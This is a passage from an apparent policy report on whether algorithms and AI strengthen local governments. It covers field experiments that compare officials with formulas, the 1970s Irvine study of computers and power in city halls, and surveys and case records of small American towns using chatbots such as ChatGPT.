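The best method takes a fair amount of work. The ministry has to give phones to a random group of advisers, withhold them from a comparison group, and measure visits in both, for instance by calling farmers. It also needs the same facts about every adviser, including test scores that few personnel files contain. It can then estimate how the response to a phone varies with factors such as age, distance and memory, and predict how advisers outside the pilot would respond. In Paraguay, advisers who did worse on the memory test responded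 more to phones, but supervisors did not pick them noticeably more often.

The 9-point estimate is probably too high. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the predictions and tested them on the same advisers, so the estimate partly reflects chance patterns that would not recur elsewhere. If phones for the best 70% raise the overall visit rate by 9 points and phones for everyone raise it by 6.4, then phones for the remaining 30% must reduce their visits by almost 9 points on average, about a third of the normal rate. So large a drop among so many people looks suspicious, though some advisers may well resent tracking. Dal Bó and colleagues cite a study in Liberia in which a monitoring device made the most motivated truck drivers less productive.

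The simpler method of targeting predicted weak performers has a similar problem. If some advisers without phones happened to have a few bad weeks, the ministry's formula will rank people like them as weak, and the same bad weeks will make phones look more effective for such people. A ministry with good data could quite plausibly match its supervisors, but how far it could beat them is much less certain.

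A ministry could also use both kinds of information, although Dal Bó and colleagues did not simulate this. Even after the researchers controlled for the measured traits, the supervisors' choices helped predict who would respond. Using both should therefore work better than using either alone, provided supervisors still answer honestly once they know how the ministry uses their answers.

Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that the benefits of decentralization will shrink as information technology improves. In the café model, headquarters acquires local knowledge, but Paraguay's ministry would have run an experiment to find a substitute for what its supervisors knew. This weakens the local side's position further, because an official who keeps her knowledge to herself can't stop the ministry from learning what it needs another way.

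This kind of experiment requires a goal that the ministry can count. Visits are easy to count, but they matter only if they help farmers. The researchers had planned to measure what farmers learned and earned, but gave this up as infeasible. They roughly estimate that the phones may have raised farm revenue by 1.4%, but the estimate is based on comparing farmers whom advisers chose to visit with those they did not.

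The supervisors also worked for a national ministry and were supposed to pursue its goal, so letting them choose who got a phone was deconcentration, not devolution. An elected council might prefer fewer visits and a new road, and no prediction of visits would resolve that disagreement. The experiment therefore provides evidence about capacity but very little about autonomy. The phones also contained no AI. They gave supervisors more information about their staff, and the prediction that outperformed the supervisors used ordinary statistics.

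The government mainly took from the study that tracking workers was valuable. According to J-PAL, the Ministry of Planning moved monitoring resources from the Ministry of Agriculture to its own programs. It also urged the health ministry, the land institute and the city of Asunción to track their workers.

### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

An experiment tested the judgment of the pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat. The board has too few inspectors for the factories it oversees, so inspectors choose which ones to visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when inspectors lose some of that choice.

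The experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a lottery that assigned 481 of them to extra inspections. Each of these plants got one extra inspection in the first quarter and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The extra visits brought the plants up to the minimum number of inspections that the national environment ministry and the board prescribe. Inspectors did not choose which plants got the extra visits.

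Inspections more than doubled, but compliance improved only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, since the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the board chose. When it chose, the board inspected half the plants less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

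This is good evidence against a uniform rule that sends inspectors everywhere equally often, the sort of rule Oates expected from a central government. It is weaker evidence for local judgment, because random choice is easy to improve on. Paraguay's supervisors also beat random choice comfortably, and did worse than the ministry only when it had data. Duflo and colleagues find that the board knew rather little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A national ministry could install the instruments for this, but so could the state board, which would then have both the measurements and its inspectors' judgment.

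### Algorithms against officials in Senegal

More recent experiments have put an algorithm in direct competition with officials. Two of them took place in Senegal's tax administration, with opposite results.

In the first, inspectors chose half of a year's tax audits, and a formula that scored each firm's risk chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion and did not reduce corruption. A more advanced machine-learning model would have raised the amount detected only moderately. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the formula chose.

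The second experiment concerned property tax in Dakar, Senegal. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighborhoods into two groups. In one, officials visited each property and estimated its rental value. In the other, officials recorded 18 features visible from the street, and a formula combined these with satellite data to estimate the value. The researchers compared both sets of estimates with valuations by licensed assessors.

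The formula reduced the average error by 45%. A version that ignored the officials' entries and relied mainly on location and building size reduced it by 56%, because officials had entered some of the features wrongly. When officials set the values themselves, they undervalued expensive properties most, so the tax came to 3.8% of the true rental value for the cheapest fifth of properties but 1.7% for the most expensive fifth.

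The officials didn't know what expensive houses were worth. Bribery, the obvious explanation, doesn't account for their mistake, because they also made it when they valued properties from photographs and had nothing to gain. Most were new to the work, and all were temporary employees with four days of training. Working in a neighborhood is evidently not enough to give someone useful local knowledge.

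Knebelmann and colleagues suggest why the audit experiment came out the other way. The auditors were highly skilled, and they were compared with a score based on international practice, which nobody had been able to fit to known cases of evasion. The property formula was fitted to 4,916 valuations by the licensed assessors, who had worked before in nearly all of the neighborhoods. The formula still relied on local expertise, but needed only a small amount to cover a whole city. The national tax office ran it, but a city that collected its own property tax could use the same method if it could pay for the first few thousand valuations.

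The officials still did better than the formula on the cheapest properties, which they were less likely to overvalue. They also did better when they met the owner or the property was rented out, presumably because someone could tell them the rent. If a government especially wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners, Knebelmann and colleagues recommend that it have officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the formula for the rest.

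Other trials suggest that workers and algorithms can do better together. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomized trial, covering 4,681 cases, of letting child-protection workers consult an algorithm's prediction when deciding what to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The workers did not follow the predictions mechanically, and notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm led them to pay more attention to information that complemented it. In simulations, workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone.

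Chicago tried something similar with a program for men at very high risk of involvement in gun violence. A predictive algorithm, neighborhood outreach workers, and prison and jail staff each identified candidates, almost 2,500 in all (University of Chicago Crime Lab 2023). There were too few places for everyone, so the researchers could compare men who got an offer with men who did not. Monica Bhatt and colleagues found that arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% among the men outreach workers had referred, although the evidence for the program as a whole was weaker. The decline was concentrated among referrals the algorithm also rated as higher-risk. The outreach workers could apparently tell who would benefit from the program, and the algorithm's ratings showed which of those men were in most danger.

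## What computers did to power in American city governments in the 1970s

The trials in Paraguay, Gujarat, Senegal and Chicago measured how well officials and formulas made decisions, not whether a new system changes who has influence inside a government. A team at the University of California, Irvine, studied that question from 1973 to 1978, when mainframes, the large central computers of the time, were spreading through American city halls. Its project, URBIS (Urban Information Systems), led to the book *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer.

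Kraemer (2004), in *Rob Kling Remembered*, traces the project to a $30 million federal program that paid six cities to build citywide information systems. He visited cities that had lost the competition and found that some were doing better with computers than the winners. He proposed studying why, but the study did not go ahead because its results could have threatened the program. The National Science Foundation later paid for a broader study.

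In 1975 the team sent questionnaires to all 403 American cities of at least 50,000 people and all 310 counties of at least 100,000. About 80% of the cities and 70% of the counties answered, according to Dutton and Kraemer (1977) in *Technology and Urban Management*. In 1976 the team did fieldwork in 42 cities. It looked for cities with extreme policies rather than sampling at random, because any effects would be easier to see there (Kraemer, Danziger and colleagues, 1976, *A Future Cities Survey Research Design for Policy Analysis*). It sorted cities by six features, such as how much they had automated and whether departments ran their own computers, and left out cities with fewer than 12 computer applications.

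The team planned to question about 50 people in each city, all of whom worked in or for the government. It left residents out, partly because it thought residents could not accurately judge the information officials received. The study can therefore show who gained inside city hall, but it has little direct evidence on whether residents were better off.

### Who gained influence

Some researchers at the time thought computers would hardly affect power, because officials could easily ignore a printout. Others expected large effects but disagreed about who would benefit. In *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, Kraemer and Dutton (1979) compared five predictions with what the team saw in the 42 cities.

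Investigators spent an average of three person-weeks in each city, interviewing officials and reading records. They wrote a history of computing there and then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official. Two investigators usually covered each city, and they settled disagreements by going back to the histories.

| Prediction | Expected winners | What the investigators found |
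|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | City managers and other top administrators | Managers gained in about 27% of cities |
| Technocratic | Planners trained in computer analysis | Planners gained in about 27% of cities |
| Old-style politics | Elected mayors and councils | Mayors gained in 19% of cities; councils gained in 5% and lost in 20% |
| Pluralist | Several kinds of official together | One group's gains did not go with gains for the others |
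| Reinforcement | Whoever was already in control | The winners varied with the city's form of government |

Computing had changed the influence of at least one kind of official in about 80% of the cities, though usually not by much. In cities where one kind of official used computers heavily, the others generally did too, which seemed at first to support the pluralist prediction. But their gains in influence did not tend to occur together, which suggested that different groups were gaining influence in different cities.

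Which group gained power depended partly on the form of government. Computing tended to favor the mayor in strong-mayor cities, where an elected mayor runs the administration, and the manager in council-manager cities, where the elected council hires a professional to run it. In larger cities, where departments already had more independence, influence shifted from the top manager toward planners and departments. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that computing tends to strengthen whoever is already in control, a pattern they named *reinforcement politics*.

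The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The investigators saw each city at one point in time and knew how it was governed, so they may have been more likely to notice a mayor's gains in a city with a powerful mayor. The planners are also hard to explain, since they were not in charge of most cities but gained power as often as managers did. Kraemer and Dutton respond that federal grants had already made planners more important by requiring needs assessments and reports. That may be true, but if researchers can attribute prior power to any group that gains, no evidence could disprove the theory. A stricter test would be to record who had power before the computers arrived.

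### Which systems cities bought, and who saw the results

The way cities chose their systems makes reinforcement easier to believe. A computer could have helped a library, a welfare office or a police department, and someone had to decide which to help first. Kraemer and Kling (1985), in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, listed 264 applications that at least one local government had used. They classified each by whether it mainly served the public or the administration, and by how much control it gave the government over the people it dealt with. A system for tracking unpaid traffic tickets, for example, serves the police and courts more than drivers.

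The average city had about 31 of these applications. Of the full list, 19% served members of the public directly without exerting much control over them, but these made up only about 10% of the applications cities had chosen. Police systems were much more popular. Some 72% of cities had at least one, and 54% of all police applications were for patrol and detective work rather than crime prevention or community relations.

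These choices do not prove that officials were protecting their own power. Payroll and tax billing are repetitive work that computers do well, and residents worried about crime and taxes. The list is also an arbitrary standard, because nobody would expect a city to pick from it at random. Kraemer and Kling's study contains two stronger pieces of evidence. Where the finance department ran the city's computers, 7.6% of applications were low-control services for the public, compared with 10.3% where an independent unit served all departments. And when federal money ran out for social service referral systems and planning databases, cities stopped supporting them but kept investing in systems closer to their main concerns.

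The referral systems had been an attempt at reform, meant to help a city's many public and private agencies work together by sharing information about clients and needs. Most of the agencies saw no benefit to themselves, and the effort collapsed. Kling studied one such system in Chattanooga, Tennessee, that IBM had praised in a brief. He found real benefits, but also infighting among agencies and failures the brief had left out. Kraemer recalls that two industry members of the project's advisory board threatened to resign over Kling's paper, and that Kling had to tone down its language. Kling's *Automated welfare client-tracking and service integration* concludes that a system for tracking welfare clients in a place he called "Riverville" mainly made the agencies more attractive to their funders, and that any gain in their internal efficiency was secondary.

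Dutton and Kraemer (1978), in *Management Utilization of Computers in American Local Governments*, found that top managers mostly used simple by-products of everyday computer work, such as budget balances or sick leave by department. These were more useful to them than sophisticated models, which were very rare. San Francisco had built a simulation of its housing market but abandoned it because keeping the data current was not worth the trouble. In one typical example of the simpler reports from the fieldwork, a list of city employees ranked by pay showed that the police dominated the top salaries. A manager with that list would be better prepared for the next pay dispute than a council member without it.

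About 44% of chief executives said that departments gave them computer-generated reports often or very often. Local legislators used such reports less. How much executives used computers was almost unrelated to how powerful the machines were. The correlation with memory capacity was −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Use was more closely related to the executive's support for computing (0.33) and to top managers' control over decisions to expand it (0.24). This fits the idea that people matter more than machines, but the best four factors together explained only 16% of the variation in use. Dutton and Kraemer suspect that much of the rest depended on whether someone on the staff was imaginative enough to see what could be learned from the existing files.

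### Findings that fit less well, and later tests

The team's survey gives some support to a rival view, that computers favor top executives in general. Dutton and Kraemer found that where executives used computer reports more, they were more likely to think computers had improved their decisions and their control over subordinates. Dutton and Kraemer infer that these executives gained power relative to lower-level staff, legislators and citizens. If that happened everywhere, computing would do more than preserve each city's existing balance of power. But the inference relies on what executives thought, and Kling distrusted their answers. He believed they were repeating what they had read in the press, because his own interviews often revealed problems that the questionnaires had missed.

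Technology can also favor centralization or decentralization because of how it works. Kraemer and King (1986), in *Centralization, Decentralization, and the Role of Information Technology in Managing the Metropolis*, give the example of police radio. Early two-way radio needed a central base, so police commanders could follow and redirect officers who had once walked their beats largely on their own. In some cities, computerized dispatch later brought police, fire and ambulance services under one center. These systems moved decisions toward the dispatcher, regardless of who had been in charge before.

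Later research mostly supported the Irvine team's findings, though team members did much of it. In *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (2003; published in a journal in 2006), Kraemer and King reviewed several decades of studies and concluded that e-government, the move of public services onto the internet, would be no different from earlier computing. Jane Fountain had expected the internet to transform American federal agencies, but her research convinced her that even innovative uses left the underlying political relationships intact. Åke Grönlund found that online democracy projects in four Swedish municipalities gave residents more contact with politicians, but the politicians still set the agenda.

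The most persuasive result in the review is that the same kind of technology had opposite effects on the number of middle managers in government organizations, depending on who controlled decisions about it. Their numbers tended to grow when middle managers were in control, but when top managers were in control, they tended to use the technology to cut middle managers, especially when money was short.

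In a more hopeful case, Santa Monica, California, set up a public network that let residents get information, send email and hold discussions with one another and with city hall, using computers at home or in public places. Kraemer and King count this as reinforcement too, because Santa Monica already had a liberal political culture that favored participation, but residents still gained something they had not had before. Even on the reinforcement view, city leaders who want to share power can use technology to do it.

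Kraemer and King also acknowledge that computers helped some reforms. Centralized accounting forced reluctant finance directors and department heads to reveal practices that fell short of professional standards, and it gave elected officials and citizens more control over public money. But this happened where reformers had already won the argument for better accounting. Kraemer and King add that systematic research on the effects of technology in government became scarce after the 1980s, so they had less evidence for their confidence about the internet than for their view of mainframes.

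### From mainframes to AI

A city government can become more capable while its residents lose influence over it. In the 42 cities, the council, where residents are most directly represented, was the only group that lost influence more often than it gained it. Residents may still have welcomed accurate bills and faster ambulances. But if the manager can produce figures for every proposal and the council cannot check them, voters have less say through the people they elect. A town that gains capacity and autonomy from AI could have the same problem.

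AI differs from a mainframe in ways that could help the weaker side. In the 1970s, managers usually got information through staff and specially written programs, on machines that the city owned. Today a clerk can ask an AI model a question in ordinary English, and a part-time council member can use one at home to go through the published budget, both without a programmer's help.

Council members still need access to the records, however. If the manager decides which files the city's AI system can search and who may use it, a council member at home has only what the city publishes. Personal computers are a cautionary example. According to Kraemer and King, staff mostly used them for word processing and other local tasks, or as terminals for the same central systems, although many people had expected them to spread power through government by putting data and expertise on every desk.

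The effects of AI could also be larger. Kraemer and Dutton think that power shifted only modestly in the 1970s because officials made limited use of computers. Each kind of official routinely used the city's data banks, which held facts about its people and economy, in only about 10% of the cities. Kraemer, Danziger and Dutton likewise found in *Automated Information Systems and Urban Decision Making* that automated information was not generally useful to most urban decision makers. A mainframe could total sick days but could not read an inspector's notes or a year of residents' complaints. AI can read both, so it lets managers examine their staff's work much more closely and lets anyone else with access examine the managers' work in the same way.

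URBIS covered only cities of 50,000 people or more, where planners, department heads and managers could compete for control of the computers. In a small town, one clerk may do most of these jobs. That leaves less influence to redistribute among officials, and the clerk's choice of AI tool may matter more than any contest between departments.

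## Small American towns using AI today

Most American municipalities are far smaller than the cities the Irvine team studied. More than 10,000 of the roughly 19,500 have fewer than 1,000 residents, according to Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026). The commentary, by Alton Henley, a business dean at a Maryland college, describes the clerk-treasurer of an Indiana town of 1,200. She runs payroll, sends utility bills, handles building permits, takes the council's minutes and answers calls about stray dogs.

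People who expect AI to help decentralized government have someone like her in mind. She can open a free chatbot in any browser, so access is hardly the obstacle. The important questions are whether a town can rely on the chatbot's work and whether larger cities gain even more from the same tools.

### What the surveys found

Researchers know little about AI use in places this small. A 2024 survey by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers, received 635 responses, 12 of them from places with fewer than 5,000 people. Eleven of those 12 reported using AI, but Henley notes that the margin of error is more than 27 percentage points. Towns that employ a professional manager, belong to an association and answer its surveys are also unlikely to be typical. Henley estimates that a proper national study, sampling from the Census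 of Governments, would cost about $200,000 and take nine months.

In 2026 the Whitburn Center for Governance and Policy Research at the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh emailed questionnaires to 404 villages and 175 cities in Wisconsin. Leaders returned 92, a response rate of 16%. About 49% of respondents said they used AI occasionally, 16% frequently, 21% rarely and 13% never, according to WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026).

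Leaders who use AI may have been more willing to answer questions about it. The 65% who use it at least occasionally amount to about 60 places. If none of the 487 places that didn't respond used AI that often, the true share would be about 10%, and if all of them did, it would be 94%. The true share is probably far from both, but the survey alone can't establish it.

The survey is more informative about how AI use varies with town size. Places whose leaders used AI occasionally or frequently had an average population of 7,403, compared with 2,279 where leaders used it rarely or never. The low response rate matters less here because the comparison is between places that answered, although a few large cities could have raised the first average. So far the smallest villages are not the keenest users, though one might have expected them to be if AI mainly helped governments with the fewest staff.

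About 58% of governments that use AI limit it to general-purpose tools for their own staff, for jobs such as drafting emails. Another 13% offer residents something like a chatbot, and 2% apply AI to what the survey called "large-scale and complex" problems. About 80 respondents used AI, so 2% is one or two governments. That figure is a poor sign of unmet demand, because the survey's example of such a problem was a backlog of benefit claims, and a village of 2,000 people doesn't have many problems of that kind. A better sign is that leaders saw the most potential in resident engagement, followed by budget modeling and policy analysis, all jobs that a larger city gives to specialists.

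*AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports similar habits in a survey of 35 Pennsylvania officials, mostly senior staff in places of 5,000 to 20,000 people. Two-thirds used generative AI (AI that produces text or images) for work at least monthly, mostly to write, summarize and take meeting notes. More than half said their workplace had rolled out a paid product such as Microsoft Copilot, but more than a quarter were using free personal accounts for town business. The sample is small and self-selected, as Silva and her co-authors say.

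For *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York, many of them from rural towns and villages. Only a third reported that their municipality already used AI, according to *New Research*, a summary by the state's association of counties (NYSAC). Part of the difference may come from the question, because a clerk who pastes a letter into ChatGPT uses AI for work, but her mayor may not think of that as the town using AI.

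### Centralia's rules and Kingsland's transcripts

On September 21, 2026, the Board of Aldermen in Centralia, a small city in central Missouri, approved rules on generative AI and a form that staff must sign. The form explains when using AI is appropriate (Hayes, 2026, *Centralia puts guardrails on city staff using generative artificial intelligence*). Experts cited in *'An extra layer of protection'* (Berlin, 2026) warned that AI tools can make people think less of their government.

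Centralia advertised a public meeting with a digital flyer containing AI-altered images (Berlin, 2026, *'It’s not foolproof'*). If a flyer like this has the wrong date, somebody will probably notice, and the city can post another. Mistakes in an ordinance or a permit decision are harder to spot and to undo. A signed form makes it difficult for employees to claim they didn't know the rules, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the documents. In an office with a handful of staff, the employee who prompted the AI may be the only one who could tell whether its answer was right.

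The fullest record of a small city government using AI comes from Kingsland, Georgia, population about 20,000. The journalist Steven Hsieh filed more than 150 public records requests with over 120 local governments for Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Some refused, and a few sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over his whole ChatGPT history, which contained 1,974 sessions on a free account from November 2023 to September 2026, an average of almost two a day.

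Spell often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off routine work and spend more time in the field managing construction projects. In December 2025 he heard talk of a data center coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and used ChatGPT to turn them into a draft ordinance for Kingsland in under a minute. ChatGPT produced most of the final text, including the standards for water and noise, and the council passed the ordinance 3–0 less than three months later.

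This is a real gain in capacity, since Kingsland had rules for data centers within a season without hiring anyone. The city may also have gained some power relative to developers. After the ordinance passed, a landowner applied to rezone about 700 acres of forest for a technology park with room for data centers (Wilkins, 2026, *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*). Without standards, the city would have had less leverage in negotiating.

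But Spell had not held the public hearing that Georgia law required for the zoning decision. When residents demanded answers, he asked ChatGPT to reword his reply "without sound like we broke the law." An in-house lawyer would probably have brought up the hearing in time. ChatGPT could have too, if Spell had asked it which steps the law required, but Kingsland lacked the expertise to know what to ask, and when a busy manager asks for a draft, ChatGPT just writes one.

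The council did not make up for this. Before the vote, one member called the ordinance "really good work" and said they did not know who had put it together. The Irvine researchers found that in cities with a council and a hired manager, computers tended to strengthen the manager, and the Kingsland vote looks like a modern case. ChatGPT helped the manager write a long technical ordinance quickly, and nobody on the council seems to have used it to question the result, though it was free to them as well.

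Kingsland's use of DeKalb's text also bears on autonomy. Oates's case for local government depends on places wanting different things and getting them. Small towns could borrow ordinances long before chatbots, and there is nothing wrong with borrowing a good one. But Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it, reviewing it or adapting it to local conditions. If hundreds of managers ask the same chatbot to adapt the same few ordinances, their towns will still have the legal right to differ but will use it less.

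It is hard to know how typical Kingsland is, because no other government gave Hsieh a comparable record. A manager who releases every chat is more open than most, but not necessarily more careless. Staff in some other governments do check chatbots' answers. HeraldNet's *Keep a mindful eye on government use of AI chatbots*, an editorial about the much larger city of Everett, Washington, quotes a staffer scolding ChatGPT for making unsupported assertions after the staffer had told it that accuracy was paramount. ChatGPT then corrected its totals.

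Everett's staff also used ChatGPT to think through policy. One uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). This is probably safer than asking for a finished law, because a person still has to answer the questions. But staff also put confidential material at risk by typing it into a company's chatbot. Officials later had to black out this material, including details of an active police investigation, before releasing some of the chats.

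### Time saved and the quality of the work

The largest time saving reported here comes from Pennsylvania's state government. Route Fifty reports that employees in a pilot running by early 2024 said AI saved them 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour workday. This figure is the employees' own estimate, and people are not good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI. They may also leave out the time a colleague later spends fixing a mistake. And unlike the clerk in Indiana, state employees have technical staff and colleagues to ask for help.

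Better measurements come mostly from private companies. National Academy of Public Administration's *Bringing AI to Main Street* (2025) collects several of them. The academy is a nonprofit that Congress chartered to advise governments, and Google commissioned the study, as the National Academy of Public Administration (2025) said when releasing it. The report is about how AI could help local economies, so it has more to say about businesses, broadband and job training than about running a town hall. The measured results it cites include these four, from 2023:

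| Workers | What changed with AI |
|---|---|
| 5,179 customer support agents | 14% more issues resolved per hour; 34% more for novices, hardly any change for experienced agents |
| 758 management consultants | 25% faster, with 40% higher quality |
| More than 400 college-educated professionals | Writing tasks 37% faster, with higher quality |
| Programmers using GitHub Copilot | Tasks 56% faster |

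AI has improved so much since 2023 that these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The results for support agents are still a clue to who benefits, since the least skilled agents gained the most and the most skilled gained hardly anything. A clerk who does six jobs is a novice at several of them, so this evidence suggests that small towns should gain more than cities with specialized staff.

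However, a call center can count how many problems its agents resolve, so it finds out quickly if the AI's advice is bad, while a town may learn that its ordinance is defective only when somebody sues. The novices also worked for a company that had experienced agents. A clerk with no lawyer to turn to has more to gain from AI's legal advice but is less able to tell when it is wrong.

The academy's report includes two examples of AI in public programs, and both depend on a large number of similar cases. In Wisconsin, an AI system trained on 4 million earlier claims handled tens of thousands of new ones and passed repeated audits, so staff dealt only with the claims it rejected. A town of 2,000 does not have 4 million claims to train a system on. In California, software that checks eligibility documents for health insurance verified 84% of them, up from 28–30%. Both results are impressive and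 were measured, although the link given for the California case leads to one of Google's own websites. According to the report, evidence of productivity gains for whole organizations is limited, and much of it is self-reported.

Work that requires judgment looks less promising. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on case notes from a child welfare agency in a large Canadian city. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. Because the notes are highly sensitive, the researchers ran Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on local machines. They asked it which notes contained information about the goals in a family's service plan, and compared its answers with their own hand-assigned labels.

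The models could help caseworkers see whether a case was making progress or had gone off course. They failed when this took judgment based on social work training, which is where caseworkers most wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model might do better, but it would still lack the information caseworkers rely on that isn't in the notes.

AI can fail at even routine tasks for mundane reasons. In the Concord Monitor's *AI in local news*, a New Hampshire writer describes trying for several weeks to get AI to take the minutes of planning board meetings. The writer spent an hour trying to teach it that "abutters," the owners of neighboring land, have nothing to do with butter. The main problem was the sound, because the AI needed everyone to have a microphone, finish their sentences and stop talking over one another. A town could buy the microphones, but that would add a cost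 to an otherwise free service.

Mistakes matter more when residents see them before any official does. Governing's *Is Your Government Ready for AI?* reports that a chatbot New York City promoted as a help to small-business owners sometimes gave them potentially illegal guidance. Older chatbots choose from fixed responses written in advance. *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites*, from the University of North Carolina School of Government's blog Coates' Canons, explains that newer ones compose each answer by predicting likely words, so they can handle more questions but can also make things up.

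New York has lawyers and technical staff, and journalists watch what it does. A wrong answer from a village's chatbot about setback rules or a tax deadline could go unnoticed for much longer. This is a good reason for the 58% of AI-using governments in the Wisconsin survey to limit the technology to internal use for now.

### The cost per resident

Suppose a town of 2,000 people and a city of 200,000 each need a specialist who costs $100,000 a year, and AI then becomes able to do the job for $10,000. In this invented example, the cost per resident is as follows:

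| | Town of 2,000 | City of 200,000 | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, $100,000 | $50 | $0.50 | $49.50 | 100 to 1 |
| AI, $10,000 | $5 | $0.05 | $4.95 | 100 to 1 |

If the job costs *F* and a place has *n* residents, each resident pays *F*/*n*. Cutting *F* to a tenth cuts the dollar gap per resident between the town and a larger place to a tenth, but the ratio between what their residents pay stays the same because it depends only on the two populations. Both sides of the argument about AI can therefore cite this table, one for the smaller gap and the other for the unchanged ratio.

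The dollar amounts matter more to a town deciding whether it can afford the service. If having the job done is worth $8 a year to each resident, it is worth paying for in any place with more than *F*/8 residents, which is 12,500 with a human specialist and 1,250 with AI. The town of 2,000 could therefore justify the AI but not the specialist. But more than half of American municipalities have fewer than 1,000 people, so they would still go without the service.

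If the city replaces its specialist, it saves $90,000, which it can spend on something else. The town never had a specialist, so it has to find another $10,000, but it gets a service it previously lacked. Which of them gains more depends on whether one values the new service or the spare money more.

Agrawal and Fox expect larger jurisdictions to have another advantage, not covered in this example, because they have more data. A city with a hundred times as many property sales or permit applications can fit a model to its own records and test the results. The Wisconsin claims system is an extreme case. Agrawal and Fox conclude that AI reinforces the familiar trade-offs of fiscal federalism.

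They add that how much governments save will depend critically on labor-intensive services such as schools. This is a reason for caution about the gains in town halls, since a chatbot that halves the time a clerk spends on letters doesn't reduce the cost of teaching a class or plowing a road.

The example also overstates the cost of human expertise, since a town of 2,000 would rarely hire a full-time specialist, and many towns share one. *Missouri towns in public records battles have one thing in common* (Smith and Goldman, 2026) reports that the firm Lauber Municipal Law sends lawyers to 174 cities in Missouri and nine in Kansas, where they act as city attorneys or prosecutors or do whatever legal work the city needs. At the same $100,000 a year, a town that needs a tenth of a lawyer's time would pay $10,000, or $5 per resident, which is no more than the AI costs.

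Sharing also has drawbacks. An alderwoman in Belle, Missouri, said that public records, which used to be free, had become more expensive to get since the firm began working for the town. Towns that buy AI together can face similar problems of control.

On the other hand, the AI may cost far less than $10,000. Kingsland's manager paid nothing, and companies often charge for office chatbots by the user, so a town with three office workers would pay for only three. At those prices the ratio is far below 100. AI and shared lawyers could also work well together. If a free chatbot did the drafting and the shared lawyer needed only a fiftieth of a year to check it, the town would pay $2,000, or $1 a head. This is probably the most realistic version of the optimistic argument, and it depends on a competent person checking the drafts.

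### What remains scarce

When Silva and her co-authors asked officials in Pennsylvania about the biggest barrier to using AI responsibly, half named a lack of staff expertise and 38% named the budget. That order makes sense if the software is nearly free. The officials most wanted to see how neighboring governments use AI and to get basic training for everyday office work. They ranked written guidance well below talking to their peers.

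However, 41% of the larger group of governments that ICMA surveyed named funding as a barrier, and 35% named outdated computer systems. AI can only use records it can access, so a town whose permits are in a filing cabinet, or in a program that cannot export them, has to put them in order before a model can search them. WisBusiness' *County leaders urged to ensure processes are well-defined before introducing AI* (2026) quotes Kevin Koenig, a data manager for Waukesha County, Wisconsin: "If we cannot describe the process, we are not ready to automate it." A small-town clerk who wants AI because she is short of time may be the only person who knows the process, and she would have to find time to write it down.

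Buying AI takes skill too. Henley's clerk hears from vendors whose products suit places ten times the size of hers. San José, California, publishes fact sheets on its suppliers' AI products, which other governments can read. A small town can rely on some of that research, but somebody still has to judge whether a tool that works for San José is right for a town with a part-time mayor. If an employee uses a free personal account instead, the town avoids the purchase but has no contract, no control over what happens to its data and perhaps no copy of the chats when the employee leaves.

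A small town can copy an AI policy more easily than it can add staff. Everett based its updated guidelines on a model from the GovAI Coalition, a group of cities that work together on AI policy, and a village could do the same in an afternoon. Coates' Canons' *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026) finds that many local governments still have no policy. Among the municipalities that answered ICMA's survey, 33% had an AI policy or framework and 30% were developing one. Most of the Pennsylvania officials had no policy, and more than half of those without one said it would be valuable.

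Better AI can supply everything on this list except legal responsibility. In ICMA's survey, 52% of municipalities called uncertainty about law or ethics a significant barrier, more than named funding. If a city passes an ordinance without a required hearing, residents will hold the city responsible, no matter who or what wrote the text. A city can pay an outside lawyer to review AI drafts before the council votes, and most small ones probably should. Council members will still need to understand what they are voting for, because residents can remove them from office.

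## Open-weight models on hardware a small government can own

Kingsland's city manager drafted an ordinance using a free account with a company that could have changed the model or closed the account at any time. Researchers working on child welfare notes in Canada had to keep their data in-house, so they ran an open-weight model on local machines. A town could do the same. It would gain autonomy, but it would have to work out how much capacity it would lose and what the setup would cost.

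### What a town controls and what it doesn't

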